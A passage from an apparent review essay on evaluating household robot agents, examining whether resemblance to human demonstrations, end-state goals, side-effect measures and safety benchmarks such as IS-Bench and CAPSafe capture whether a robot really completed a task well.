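The choice of tasks also favoured it, since the team kept only 14 of the 27 that the agent had practised. Finding out how much the recordings contributed would require repeating the practice without them. Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that recordings help, because it used the same model in every condition.

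### When the robot does better than the person

A demonstration is a poor upper limit if robots can be faster or more reliable than the people who recorded it. There is some evidence that robots can be faster. Larchenko and colleagues' network predicts movements at the pace of the recordings, but the robot carries out each batch of 26 in the time of 13, about twice as fast. That speed doesn't make it better at household tasks than its demonstrators. Its mean Q-score across the 100 tasks was 0.392, and a robot that moves quickly may still finish late if it drops things.

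The network can also recover from mistakes, although the recorded demonstrations contain hardly any examples of this. After dropping a beetroot, the robot picked it up and carried on. Compared with a clean demonstration, every action in the recovery is extra.

Agents that learn by exploring have reached high reliability on some tasks. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* tested an agent on 11 simulated tasks for robots with dexterous hands. The agent saw pictures of the finished result but no demonstrated movements. After 32 practice episodes per task, its programs succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on average, compared with 54.1% for the best of the benchmark's original baselines, which had learned from 100 demonstrations per task. The agent outperformed policies that imitate people, but showing that it outperformed the people themselves would require the demonstrators' own success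 rate under the same conditions.

Agents that reason about every move are slow. In the Challenge, the GPT-6 Astra agent's episodes took about 17 times longer than the simulated time they covered. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that on a real humanoid, the model spent about 90% of each run reasoning, and a single attempt to manipulate an object took over an hour. Turning what the agent has learned into a program removes most of this delay. In the air fryer task, doing so cut the time spent outside the robot's movements and measurements from 72 minutes to 18 seconds.

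A robot can improve on part of a demonstration without being better overall. In the coffee example, a two-armed robot might open the machine with one gripper while taking a capsule with the other. It could finish sooner than the person whose demonstration produced R, but a reference procedure that lists actions one after another can't represent simultaneous actions. A scorer would have to write one of them first, and could then penalize the robot for an order it never followed.

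## Does resemblance to a demonstration predict a completed task?

Penalizing a few good attempts could be acceptable if agents that act more like the demonstrator nearly always complete more tasks. Researchers have tested whether they do, using lists of actions in simulated kitchens and the movements of robot arms.

### How a cooking video becomes a test

The videos behind Ego2World come from HD-EPIC, a dataset of 41 hours of unscripted cooking in nine kitchens, with detailed written annotations. Cheng and colleagues convert these annotations in four steps:

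1. A language model groups consecutive narrated steps into operations, such as fetching an ingredient. The benchmark has 9,130 of these groups.
2. The researchers translate more than 300 kinds of verb in the annotations into 155 types of action that the simulator can carry out.
3. Software checks that the groups cover the whole narration, and a language model reviews the doubtful ones.
4. The software extracts 8,306 rules about what actions require and what they change, then replays the cook's actions to find the state of the kitchen after each group. People checked 1,247 of the rules.

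The researchers also had a language model write the objects, states and changes directly from the narration. In 50 sampled cases, only 6% of the results replayed in the simulator, or 12% when the model checked its own work first. All of the compiled versions replayed, as expected, since the pipeline already includes a replay check.

During a test, the simulator tracks the true state of the kitchen while the agent keeps its own record of what it believes. The agent gets a picture of its current area, taken from the start of the video, and a written list of what has changed there since. In one task, it opened the coffee machine and tried to insert a capsule it hadn't found yet. When this failed, it looked at a picture of the storage cabinet, saw a capsule there and made the coffee.

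### What the scores measure

F1 in Ego2World compares only the types of action, not the objects involved. Cheng and colleagues report three other main scores:

- **TSR** is the share of tasks that count as successful under the benchmark's criterion.
- **TCR** is the share of the reference procedure's key actions that the agent completed.
- **WSR**, the world-state success rate, compares the agent's end state with the one that results from replaying the demonstration.

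To calculate WSR, the scorer first lists every pair of an object *o* and an attribute *a*, such as location or contents, that the demonstration changed:

C = {(*o*, *a*) : demo(*o*, *a*) ≠ start(*o*, *a*)}

WSR = (number of pairs in C for which agent(*o*, *a*) = demo(*o*, *a*)) / (number of pairs in C)

Here start, demo and agent are the attribute's values at the start, after the replayed demonstration and after the agent's attempt. Suppose replaying R changes six attributes: the machine is now open, loaded and switched on, the capsule is in the machine, and the cup is under the spout and contains coffee. Plan A matches all six and scores 1. Plan B, without the cup, matches four and scores 0.67, although there is no coffee. An agent that used a cafetière instead of the machine would match only the contents of the cup and score 0.17.

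WSR therefore also measures resemblance, but to the demonstrator's end state instead of their actions. TCR depends on the demonstration too, because it counts the reference's key actions. Even TSR isn't fully independent, since Cheng and colleagues derive the goal states from the recorded sequence. When these scores disagree with F1, we can conclude only that one kind of resemblance doesn't guarantee another, not that resemblance fails to predict success.

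### Where the rankings reverse

Cheng and colleagues' main comparison covers seven agents on 47 tasks. One follows rule templates, and another is a symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that the rules allow. The other five use a language model. "Flow" agents get a description of the current state, and "Diff" agents also get a list of state changes. "Explore" agents can look at pictures of other areas, and "Memory" agents can do this too and keep a lasting record of what they find.

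| Agent | F1 | TSR | TCR | WSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule templates | 0.801 | 0.915 | 0.609 | 0.239 |
| Symbolic planner | 0.865 | 0.851 | 0.579 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Feedback | 0.768 | 0.936 | 0.754 | 0.321 |
| Flow-Memory | 0.773 | 0.894 | 0.731 | 0.352 |
| Diff-Feedback | 0.726 | 0.830 | 0.663 | 0.304 |
| Diff-Explore | 0.796 | 0.915 | 0.772 | 0.342 |
| Diff-Memory | 0.761 | 0.894 | 0.723 | 0.289 |

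The symbolic planner has the best F1 and the worst TCR. Cheng and colleagues explain that a planner can choose the right types of action but apply them to the wrong object or in the wrong part of the kitchen. The differences in TSR are too small to conclude much from, as the best agent succeeded in 44 tasks and the worst in 39.

The reversal comes from comparing different kinds of agent. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores rank the agents in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The rank correlation between F1 and TCR is −0.32 for all seven agents but 0.90 for the five that use a language model. Five agents is a very small sample, but the same pattern appears with real robots.

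A second comparison changes only the agent's language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each completed runs on 171 tasks. Claude had a lower F1 (0.662 against 0.773) but a higher TCR (0.803 against 0.759), and their TSRs were almost the same. But the two models with the highest F1 of the six tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also had the highest TSR and TCR. F1 was a rough guide to completion in this comparison, though the number of tasks ranged from 117 to 183 across models.

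The most striking reversal is between an agent with a lasting memory and a "reactive" language model, which replans after each step but has no lasting memory. The reactive model has a higher F1 (0.818 against 0.773) but a much lower TSR (0.641 against 0.894). Cheng and colleagues report both results for the same 92 tasks, but while 0.641 is 59 out of 92, no whole number out of 92 gives 0.894, which is 42 out of 47. The two agents therefore seem to have attempted different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

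It is also unclear how much memory helps. None of the differences between memory designs was statistically significant in the researchers' tests. When agents did several tasks in a row without a reset, memory reduced how often they consulted pictures from 8.0 times per task to about 3.5, but the agent without memory had a slightly higher F1 and TCR.

WSR is harder still to interpret. A language model that wrote its whole plan at the start, with no feedback, scored 0.994 on WSR but only 0.435 on TSR. The Flow-Memory agent also appears in a later comparison as "Belief-Memory", with the same F1, TSR and TCR, but with a WSR of 0.927 instead of 0.352. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. They say that WSR can look high when unchanged attributes dominate, but their formula leaves out attributes that the demonstration didn't change. Including those attributes in some calculations and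 not others would explain the difference, but nothing in the paper confirms that this happened.

F1 is well above WSR for all seven agents in the table but below WSR in the later comparisons, so the paper's conclusion that action overlap "overestimates physical-state success" depends on which version of WSR is right. The demonstrations are also an imperfect standard, since the simulator accepted only 58.9% of their individual actions when the researchers replayed them.

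### Four policies on a real arm

Ego2World's simulator either carries out an action perfectly or rejects it, so an agent can't perform one badly. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tests resemblance on a real robot, where movements have to be accurate. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball lying among red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5) on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured the action error of 82 trained versions on 25 demonstrations held out from training, and compared it with the results of 930 rollouts on the arm.

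If low error predicts success, the rank correlation between the two should be close to −1. Cowling also simulated the correlation expected if only the number of training demonstrations mattered. Diffusion Policy has two rows below because Cowling also trained it on recordings trimmed to start when the demonstrator first moves.

| Policy | Error and success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among versions with the same number |
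|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Within each type, versions with lower action error succeeded more often, but differences in the number of demonstrations they learned from would explain this. If one version is known to have learned from 200 demonstrations and another from 12, measuring their action error adds little to a prediction of which will succeed more often.

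The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Most versions had about ten rollouts, which leaves an uncertainty of around 15 percentage points in each success rate. Versions of SmolVLA trained on the same data also differed by only about 1% in action error. Even if smaller errors slightly raised success rates, the effect would probably not have shown up in this experiment.

Across policy types, those with lower action error generally succeeded less often. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

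Part of this inversion comes from how Cowling measured the error. Each policy outputs a batch of movements before taking a new observation, and predictions get worse further into the future. ACT's score covers 100 steps and Diffusion Policy's only 24, which favours Diffusion Policy. SmolVLA and π0.5 both use 50 steps, so their errors can be compared directly. At 200 demonstrations the errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

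### The arm that never moved

Nearly all of the difference between those two policies comes from rollouts in which the arm never leaves its starting position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and 96% of untrimmed Diffusion Policy's, but in none of π0.5's or ACT's. At 200 demonstrations, when the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

Action error can't detect when a policy gets stuck holding still, because it measures what the policy would do in situations from the recordings, and in every recording the demonstrator eventually moved. Suppose someone pauses for a second before reaching for the coffee machine. The recorded action during that second is to hold still, so a policy that holds still has no error on those frames. The next frames show the person's arm already moving, and the policy may predict the rest of the motion very well. But in a rollout, the arm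 moves only if the policy moves it. If the policy holds still, it sees the same scene again and continues to hold still.

Cowling's trimmed recordings support this explanation. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 2 of 40 rollouts when trained on the full recordings and in 34 of 70 when trained without the motionless opening. Trimming made its action error look slightly worse, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because trimming also removed frames from the test recordings. Lighting also contributed, since the room was dimmer during the rollouts than during the demonstrations. The policy trained on full recordings started in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 for the same versions in dim light.

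Action error looks much more useful if we leave out the rollouts in which the arm never moved. For SmolVLA, action error had a correlation of −0.81 with success among rollouts that started, but −0.18 with how often the arm started. Cowling recommends reporting how often the arm starts separately from how often it succeeds once started. The study covers one task on one arm, so the share of failures that action error misses could be very different on other tasks or arms.

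### Why small errors grow

Never starting is an extreme case of a more general problem with action error. It is measured from the demonstrator's position at every moment of the recording, however badly the policy did the moment before. In a rollout, the policy has to continue from wherever its last action left it. Errors then compound because a mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation in which further mistakes are more likely.

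Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action in 1% of recorded situations, and a rollout takes 300 actions, or ten seconds at 30 actions a second. Scored against a recording of that length, the policy makes three mistakes on average. In the worst case for a rollout, the first mistake puts the robot in an unfamiliar situation and every later action is wrong too. The chance of making no mistakes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and in this worst case an average of about 206 of the 300 actions are wrong.

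More generally, let ε be the chance of a mistake in each recorded situation and *T* the number of actions. The expected number of wrong actions is ε*T* on the recording and approximately ε*T*²/2 in the worst-case rollout, as long as ε*T* is small. In that worst case, doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the number of wrong actions. Real policies do better when they can recover from mistakes, like the network that picked up a beetroot it had dropped. But two policies with the same action error can differ greatly in how well they recover, and clean recordings provide little evidence of that difference.

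An experiment with simulated households suggests how large the effect can be. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) studied robots that learn a person's routines and, without being asked, move objects to where the person will need them. Two existing systems had F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677 against a fixed record of what people did. When Patel and Chernova let the robots' actions change the home and had a language model decide how the user would respond, the scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002, respectively. The system that had scored higher on the record now created so much extra work that the user had to take about 160% more actions.

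With a simpler scripted user, the scores were 0.264 and 0.296, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how the simulated user behaves. Anticipating someone's needs is also a different task from repeating a demonstrated chore. But like a policy in a rollout, the robots had to act in a home that didn't match the record once they had put a bowl in the wrong place.

Action error is also unreliable when more than one action would work. A person demonstrating how to get a cup from behind a kettle might reach around the left side of the kettle. A robot that reaches around the right side will get the cup but have a large error. A robot that steers halfway between the two routes will have a smaller error but hit the kettle.

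### When lower error goes with success

The clearest evidence that action error predicts success comes from *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They trained 50 policies on 23 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, using five model sizes, five amounts of data and two training runs for each combination. The rank correlation between action error and success was −0.98. In all 40 comparisons between one amount of data and the next larger one, the policy trained on more data had lower error and succeeded more often.

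As in Cowling's study, the amount of data could be responsible for much of this. But Yang and colleagues trained models of five sizes on each amount of data, so we can compare models that learned from the same amount. If we average the two training runs, the rank correlation between action error and success across the five sizes is between about −0.5 and −1 at every amount. Much of that comes from the smallest model, which had the highest error and the lowest success each time. Still, action error seems to help somewhat in predicting success here, even when the number of demonstrations is the same.

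Noise may explain part of the disagreement with Cowling, who ran about ten attempts with most policies, while Yang and colleagues ran 3,450 with each. It is also easier to keep test conditions close to those of the demonstrations in a simulation, and Cowling's robot arm was tested in a darker room.

Yang and colleagues warn against using small differences in error to choose between policies. When they let a policy consider its last ten observations instead of five, the average error fell from 0.138 to 0.132, but the success rate also fell, from 50.7% to 48.3%. Error fell on 20 of the 23 tasks, while the success rate fell on 15.

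In another of their experiments, a simulated robot had to put three blocks in order and press a button. A policy with the usual training succeeded in 13 of 100 attempts, although it arranged the blocks correctly in 99. The researchers trained a second version to push slightly further down than the demonstrator had, and it succeeded in 95. In one pair of attempts from the same starting position, the first policy pressed the button down 1.5 mm and the second 5.0 mm, just past the required depth. The two versions' code also differed in other ways, so the change in training may not explain the whole gain. Still, success in that pair depended on a few millimetres, which would hardly affect an average taken over the whole movement.

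In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) examined validation loss, the training objective calculated on unseen demonstrations, which is slightly different from resemblance to a demonstration. They tested versions of simulated policies saved throughout training. The version with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best version. In a task that required putting a square nut on a rod, the best version succeeded 80.7% of the time, and the one with the lowest validation loss 2.7%.

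Validation loss can rise while action error falls. Cowling found that as training continued, Diffusion Policy's validation loss rose to three to five times its starting value, while its action error on the largest training set fell by up to 29%. This type of policy learns by repairing movements that the training software has deliberately corrupted. The loss averages over repairs at every level of corruption, but the robot carries out only the finished movement. Mandlekar and colleagues' results are therefore a strong warning against choosing by validation loss, but they don't show that choosing by action error would have been as bad.

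### Resemblance at the moments that matter

If most of a movement can vary without harm, error averaged over the whole movement will include many irrelevant differences. A gripper carrying a bottle can take a higher or lower path, but it has to be in the right place when it closes. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures error only at critical moments, such as grasping or inserting an object. An AI agent watches each demonstration and marks those moments. The method also smooths the policy's output as the robot would during a rollout, and allows small differences in timing.

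Across 27 simulated policies, these changes strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87. Most of the gain came from measuring error only at critical moments, which alone brought the correlation to −0.78. The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which had the lowest error under the new measure.

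Ordinary error predicted success especially poorly when Huang and colleagues varied only the amount of training data. Its correlation with success was +0.90, meaning that higher error went with more success, while the new measure's correlation was −0.70. In Yang and colleagues' results, by contrast, more data reliably reduced error and increased success. Huang and colleagues compared only five policies, so the inversion may not be typical, but it shows that an apparently simple relationship between data, error and success can fail to hold for another set of policies.

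The new measure also depends on whose demonstrations the scorer uses. For two tasks on a real arm, folding a towel and unplugging something, different people recorded the training data and the test demonstrations. Correlations were weaker and less consistent for these tasks, and for unplugging in new surroundings the correlations for both measures had the wrong sign. A policy could get a worse score just because it had learned one person's style and the scorer compared it with another's.

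Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can misjudge a policy that succeeds in a way no demonstrator used. The robot that opened an air fryer gripped the handle from above at the kind of moment they would mark as critical, so limiting the comparison to that moment would give its unusual grip more weight in the result.

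## Is the end state all that people want from the robot?

Resemblance to a demonstration doesn't reliably show whether a robot has finished its task, so checking the result directly seems better. But someone who asks for coffee also wants the vase to stay on the table and the tap to be turned off after use, and a goal that mentions only coffee includes neither requirement.

### Side effects

In BEHAVIOR, Srivastava and colleagues define two measures of how much a robot disturbs a home. Kinematic disarrangement is the displacement the robot causes, and logical disarrangement is how much it changes the facts about the scene, such as "the vase is on the table". A scorer can compare the start with the end or add up every change along the way. Srivastava and colleagues give no formula, so the example below uses the simplest reading, which is to add up distances and count changed facts.

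Suppose a robot makes coffee, but also pushes a sugar bowl 30 cm aside and 20 cm back, knocks a vase off the table and leaves a tap running. Leaving out changes to the coffee machine itself, the totals are:

| What the robot did | Displacement, start to end | Displacement, added up | Facts changed, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the cup from the shelf to the spout | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 2 |
| Moved the capsule from its box to the machine | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 2 |
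| Filled the cup with coffee | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pushed the sugar bowl aside and back | 0.1 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
| Knocked the vase onto the floor | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 2 |
| Left the tap running | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.8 m | 2.2 m | 8 |

A person who did only the first three things would score 0.9 m and 5 facts. The robot's displacement from start to end was therefore twice the person's, and it changed 1.6 times as many facts. Srivastava and colleagues recommend this comparison because some chores require much more movement than others. They collected 500 demonstrations in virtual reality mainly to supply the human figures.

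The sugar bowl doesn't affect the logical measure, because it stays on the counter, and the tap doesn't affect the kinematic one. Neither measure distinguishes a fallen vase from a cushion that fell the same distance.

Someone who prefers to score outcomes could reply that the goal should have included "the vase is on the table". A more general fix is to require that everything the goal doesn't mention stays as it was, so nobody has to anticipate the vase. But if this rule were applied strictly, every robot would fail, since making coffee uses up a capsule and some water. A limit such as "no more than 1.5 times a person's disarrangement" would allow for that, but a robot could break something small and stay within it. It is therefore better to have a person review attempts with high disarrangement than to fail them automatically.

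### The quality of a success

Two robots can reach the same end state with very different skill. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) tested six trained policies on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Besides success and progress, it measured qualities such as path length, collisions and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). The policy with the highest success rate on a task came first in only 34 of the 104 comparisons on other measures.

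In a box-packing task, for example, π0.5 succeeded in 54% of attempts and ACT in 48%, a difference too small to tell which did better. But ACT's average jerk was about a quarter of π0.5's (6.8 against 27.6 m/s³), and its grippers travelled 1.7 metres, compared with 4.6 for π0.5.

It is less clear that ACT packed the box better. The human demonstrations had an average jerk of 28.2 m/s³, about the same as π0.5's. Wang and colleagues think that people steering a robot make many small corrections, and that the policies' smoothness comes from how they generate movements, not from better control. The difference in path length is more convincing, since people needed only 1.3 metres. But the policies' averages include failed attempts, and a robot that gets stuck early may not travel far.

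Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this problem by also comparing successful attempts alone. They use a process reward model, a network that watches a video of an attempt and estimates how far the task has progressed. If Φ is this estimate, from 0 to 1, then:

efficiency = Φ(end) × max(0, Φ(end) − Φ(start)) / (sum of all rises and falls in Φ)

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An attempt that progresses steadily from 0 to 1 has an efficiency of 1. If progress rises to 0.6, falls back to 0.4 and then reaches 1, the rises and falls add up to 1.4, so the efficiency is 0.71.

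On a simulated task of handing over a microphone, each policy made 50 attempts. These are the results for three of them, with efficiency as a percentage:

| Policy | Efficiency of successes | Attempts completed | Efficiency of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 94.9 | 44% | 66.0 |
| π0 | 88.4 | 98% | 88.1 |
| RDT | 84.5 | 100% | 84.2 |

Diffusion Policy had the most efficient successes but failed more than half the time. Ji and colleagues suggest that it works well when nothing goes wrong but recovers poorly from mistakes. It may also have succeeded mostly from easy starting positions. If so, its average efficiency leaves out harder cases that the other two policies completed. A fairer comparison would use only starting positions from which all three succeeded.

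The process reward model also determines which attempts count as complete, so an error in its estimates can affect every number in the table. In a separate test on 1,800 pairs of moments from robot and human recordings, it correctly distinguished progress from regression in 83% of them, and in 80% of those with the smallest changes. Misjudged small changes would look like backtracking and lower a policy's measured efficiency.

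Even with these two studies, it makes sense to keep putting success first, since few people would choose a robot that moves elegantly but usually drops the microphone. Wang and colleagues found that success rate varied more between policies, relative to its average, than any other measure. This was partly because most of their policies rarely succeeded, which made the average small. As policies become more reliable, their success rates will converge, and the quality of their successes will matter more when choosing between them.

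What counts as quality also depends on the task. Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, infer where a task needs precision from 30 successful simulated runs, which come from a motion-planning program instead of people. The method has three steps:

1. Divide each run into stages, such as approaching, grasping and releasing, so that the same point in the task lines up across runs.
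2. At each point, measure how much the position and angle of one object relative to another vary between runs. If they vary by less than 4 mm in some direction, treat that direction as constrained.
3. Penalize a new attempt only when it strays further in a constrained direction than the 30 runs normally did.

If *c* is the average penalty, the score is exp(−*c*/2) when the objects end in the right positions and 0 when they don't. A penalty of 1 gives a score of 0.61. In the coffee task, suppose all 30 runs put the cup within a few millimetres of the same spot, but the direction of the handle varied widely. A robot would lose points for placing the cup well away from that spot, but not for how it turned the handle.

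Fifteen people then rated 105 attempts by three learned policies. Among the 81 successful attempts, the rank correlation between the precision score and the average rating was 0.61, compared with 0.42 for short paths and 0.33 for low jerk. When the robot had to insert a peg, shorter and smoother attempts got worse ratings because people preferred careful alignment. When it had to close a drawer, low jerk matched the ratings better than the precision score did.

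People can therefore see differences in quality that a pass-or-fail score does not capture, but they agree less about them. Agreement between individual raters was 0.82 for all attempts and 0.58 for the successful ones.

A goal could include some of this, for example by requiring that the box with the hole hasn't moved once the peg is in. This would fail a robot that shoved the box out of place, but not one that scraped the peg against the box before inserting it.

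### Hazards along the way

If a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the end state looks fine, but the apple has touched the dirt. In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue for checking hazards while the robot works. They built 161 household scenarios with 388 hazards, based on BEHAVIOR's tasks. Each safety condition is tied to a risky action and must hold either before it (the plate is clean before the apple goes on) or at some point after it (the stove is off after cooking).

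*SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to hazards that depend on how objects are arranged, such as moving an object that has another on top of it. Its main test has 248 such cases. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed and the share they completed while meeting every applicable safety condition.

| Benchmark | Model | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
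| IS-Bench | GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| IS-Bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| SafeRelBench | GPT-5.4 | 73% | 40% |
| SafeRelBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 39% |

About half of the successes were unsafe by the benchmarks' own conditions. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) similarly reports frequent safety violations in successful runs and finds that models with higher success rates weren't correspondingly safer.

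*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a full written description of each scene, so they don't have to spot hazards in a picture. Its 243 tasks are set in TEACh's simulated homes and have an average of 12 potential hazards each. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.2% of the tasks safely, and the other eight models each completed less than 65% safely. In a separate test that asked about one action at a time, Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of unsafe actions but also labelled 22.7% of safe actions unsafe. A model can therefore recognize nearly every unsafe action in isolation and still fail to avoid them in a long plan.

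Stronger models have since appeared, so these rates are probably out of date as estimates of how safe agents are. They are still good evidence that a success rate can hide many hazards.

A goal predicate could cover many of these hazards. In Farag and colleagues' average scene, about seven of the 12 hazards concern the state in which the robot leaves the kitchen, such as an open fridge or a burner still on. In IS-Bench, about three quarters of the conditions apply after the risky action, and many of those would be visible at the end. But GPT-4o met 81.5% of the conditions that applied after a risky action and only 16.7% of those that applied before one. An end-state check would therefore be least reliable for the conditions that apply before a risky action, which GPT-4o usually missed.

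For the remaining hazards, an author can write path conditions, as these benchmarks do. When Lu and colleagues included the conditions in GPT-4o's instructions, its safe success doubled to 67.5%, and its overall success fell only slightly, to 76.3%. A vaguer instruction to identify the hazards first and plan around them lowered overall success to 53.8% and left safe success at 33.8%. Stating the conditions is useful for someone who wants a safe robot, but the test then measures whether the model follows safety rules instead of whether it notices hazards.

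Some hazards are also hard to write as conditions on facts like "the plate is clean". *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, points out that a robot can finish a task despite unstable grasps, excessive force or near misses. If a robot's arm swings past someone's face without touching it, none of the facts in a typical household goal change. A scorer would need to record distances and forces throughout the attempt, and someone would have to decide what distance counts as unsafe.

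### Procedures that nobody demonstrated

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome favours whatever procedure reaches the goal most often, whether or not a demonstrator used it. Suppose every demonstrator lifts the cup and sets it under the spout, but a robot trained this way learns to slide the cup along the counter. If the goal is only that the cup ends up with coffee in it, both methods get the same score.

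Sliding the cup might be an improvement. A robot that never lifts the cup can't drop it, and nothing is likely to go wrong if the cup is empty and the counter is clear. The robot that gripped an air fryer's handle from above is a real example of a useful departure.

But sliding could also be a fault, for several reasons that call for different remedies:

- It may work only because the cup always started level with the machine during training. Testing in more varied kitchens would show this without any change to the goal.
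- The robot may push the sugar bowl off the counter with the cup. A side-effect measure would record this.
- The cup may scratch the counter. The scorer can detect this only if the world state includes scratches.
- The person may have asked the robot to *lift* the cup, which calls for a path condition.

If none of these applies, there seems to be little reason for a robot to lose marks for sliding the cup, but a score based on demonstrations would still penalize it. Genua and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a valid strategy as a deviation if it is absent from the 30 runs. But the method also lowered the score of a robot that dragged a bin while releasing a ball into it, which seems right if the bin was meant to stay put. Geometry alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether an unfamiliar movement is a good strategy or a careless one.

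### Who would know to write it down?

In principle, a task author can add a predicate or path condition for nearly everything above, as long as the scorer can measure it. This makes the end-state position easy to defend against any particular example, but the author has to think of each behavior before the robot does it.

Benchmark designers partly use language models for this job. For IS-Bench, they used GPT-4o to generate safety principles for typical household scenes, and people removed those that were very rare or difficult to simulate. GPT-4o then translated the remaining 30 principles, such as turning off a burner after use, into formal conditions for each task. This is a reasonable way to cover common dangers. But rare hazards matter more for a robot that works in a million homes than in a benchmark with 161 scenarios, and hazards that are hard to simulate may be just as dangerous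 in a real kitchen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores depend on how complete the written conditions are.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether agents could name the hazards before starting, and GPT-4o named 53.3% of them. When it received the conditions in writing, it met 91.2% of those that applied. For this model, following a list of conditions was much easier than coming up with one. The comparison is a little unfair because some hazards appear only when the robot opens a cupboard, but a person writing a goal also has to anticipate hazards like these.

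Other requirements depend on the household. The freelancers who wrote BEHAVIOR's goals described what they considered the core of each chore. They couldn't have known that one family keeps its best cups for guests or that someone's inhaler must stay by the bed. Only the people who live there can specify these requirements, and they may not think to mention them until something goes wrong.

A demonstration can help fill these gaps. It gives a rough standard for side effects, because if a person made coffee without moving the vase, the robot probably can too. Several demonstrations can also show which details people keep fixed. Genua and colleagues note that if a can's label faced the user in every demonstration, their method would learn to require that. They see this as a way to adapt the score to someone's preferences without anyone writing a rule.

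As with the order of steps, though, a detail that never varies may be only a habit, such as always placing a cup with the handle to the right. Small samples make it harder to tell habits from requirements. Genua and colleagues' method identified the correct number of constraints in 94.3% of checks with 30 runs but in 82.4% with five, because directions that were free hadn't yet varied.

People's recordings may also be a poor guide to how much precision a task needs. Genua and colleagues had people steer a real arm through two placing tasks, 180 times each, and judged every attempt successful by eye. The average precision scores were 0.61 and 0.62, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 when a program planned the movements. Limits learned from the people's recordings would probably have been looser than limits learned from the program's. Recordings of people who steer carelessly and still succeed also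 make careless steering look acceptable.

Prohibitions are the hardest requirements to infer from demonstrations. In a hundred recordings of people heating soup, perhaps nobody puts a metal spoon or a wooden one in the microwave, so the recordings don't show that the metal spoon is dangerous and the wooden one merely pointless. A recording also can't show how someone handles a hazard that wasn't there. A person who always takes a clean plate from the cupboard never demonstrates that dirty plates need washing.

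Recording the same task in different conditions would help show which rules people follow. Farag and colleagues used the same idea when they wrote pairs of example plans, one for a safe kitchen and one for the same kitchen with hazards added. If someone washes a plate only when it is dirty, the difference between the two recordings is good evidence of a rule. But whoever sets up the recordings must already have thought to include a dirty plate.

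## Can a goal be written without bringing the demonstrated procedure back in?

Whoever writes a goal from a recording has to decide which details to keep. If they keep too many, robots that do the job the demonstrator's way will still score higher, even though the scorer checks only the result. The demonstrated procedure can also return through parts of the test that few people would consider part of the goal, such as the time limit or the simulator's rules.

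### A goal copied from the end state

The quickest way to get a goal from a recording is to replay it and write down what changed. Ego2World derives its goals this way, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some acceptable alternative plans may therefore get less credit.

To see how much less, suppose replaying the demonstrated procedure R changes five facts about the kitchen. (The earlier WSR example had six because it counted "the machine is loaded" separately from "the capsule is in the machine".) Plan C also makes coffee, but it uses a different capsule, then closes the machine, switches it off and carries the cup to the table. Plan B, as before, follows R but forgets the cup.

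| Fact after replaying R | Plan C (works) | Plan B (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule 1 is in the machine | no | yes |
| The machine is open | no | yes |
| The machine is on | no | yes |
| Cup 1 is under the spout | no | no |
| Cup 1 contains coffee | yes | no |
| Share of facts matched | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Plan C loses most of its marks for tidying up and for bringing the coffee to the table. It loses the rest for its choice of capsule, although Ego2World's coffee task has two capsules in the same cabinet and either would work. Requiring all five facts instead of counting how many are met wouldn't help, because then both plans would fail.

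### Length and time limits

ALFRED compares an agent's efficiency with that of a reference demonstration. If the demonstration has *n* actions and the agent takes *m*, Shridhar and colleagues turn each score *s* into a path-weighted score:

weighted score = *s* × *n* / max(*n*, *m*)

If the demonstration took 50 actions, an agent that succeeds in 100 scores 0.5. An agent that succeeds in 30 scores 1, the same as one that takes 50.

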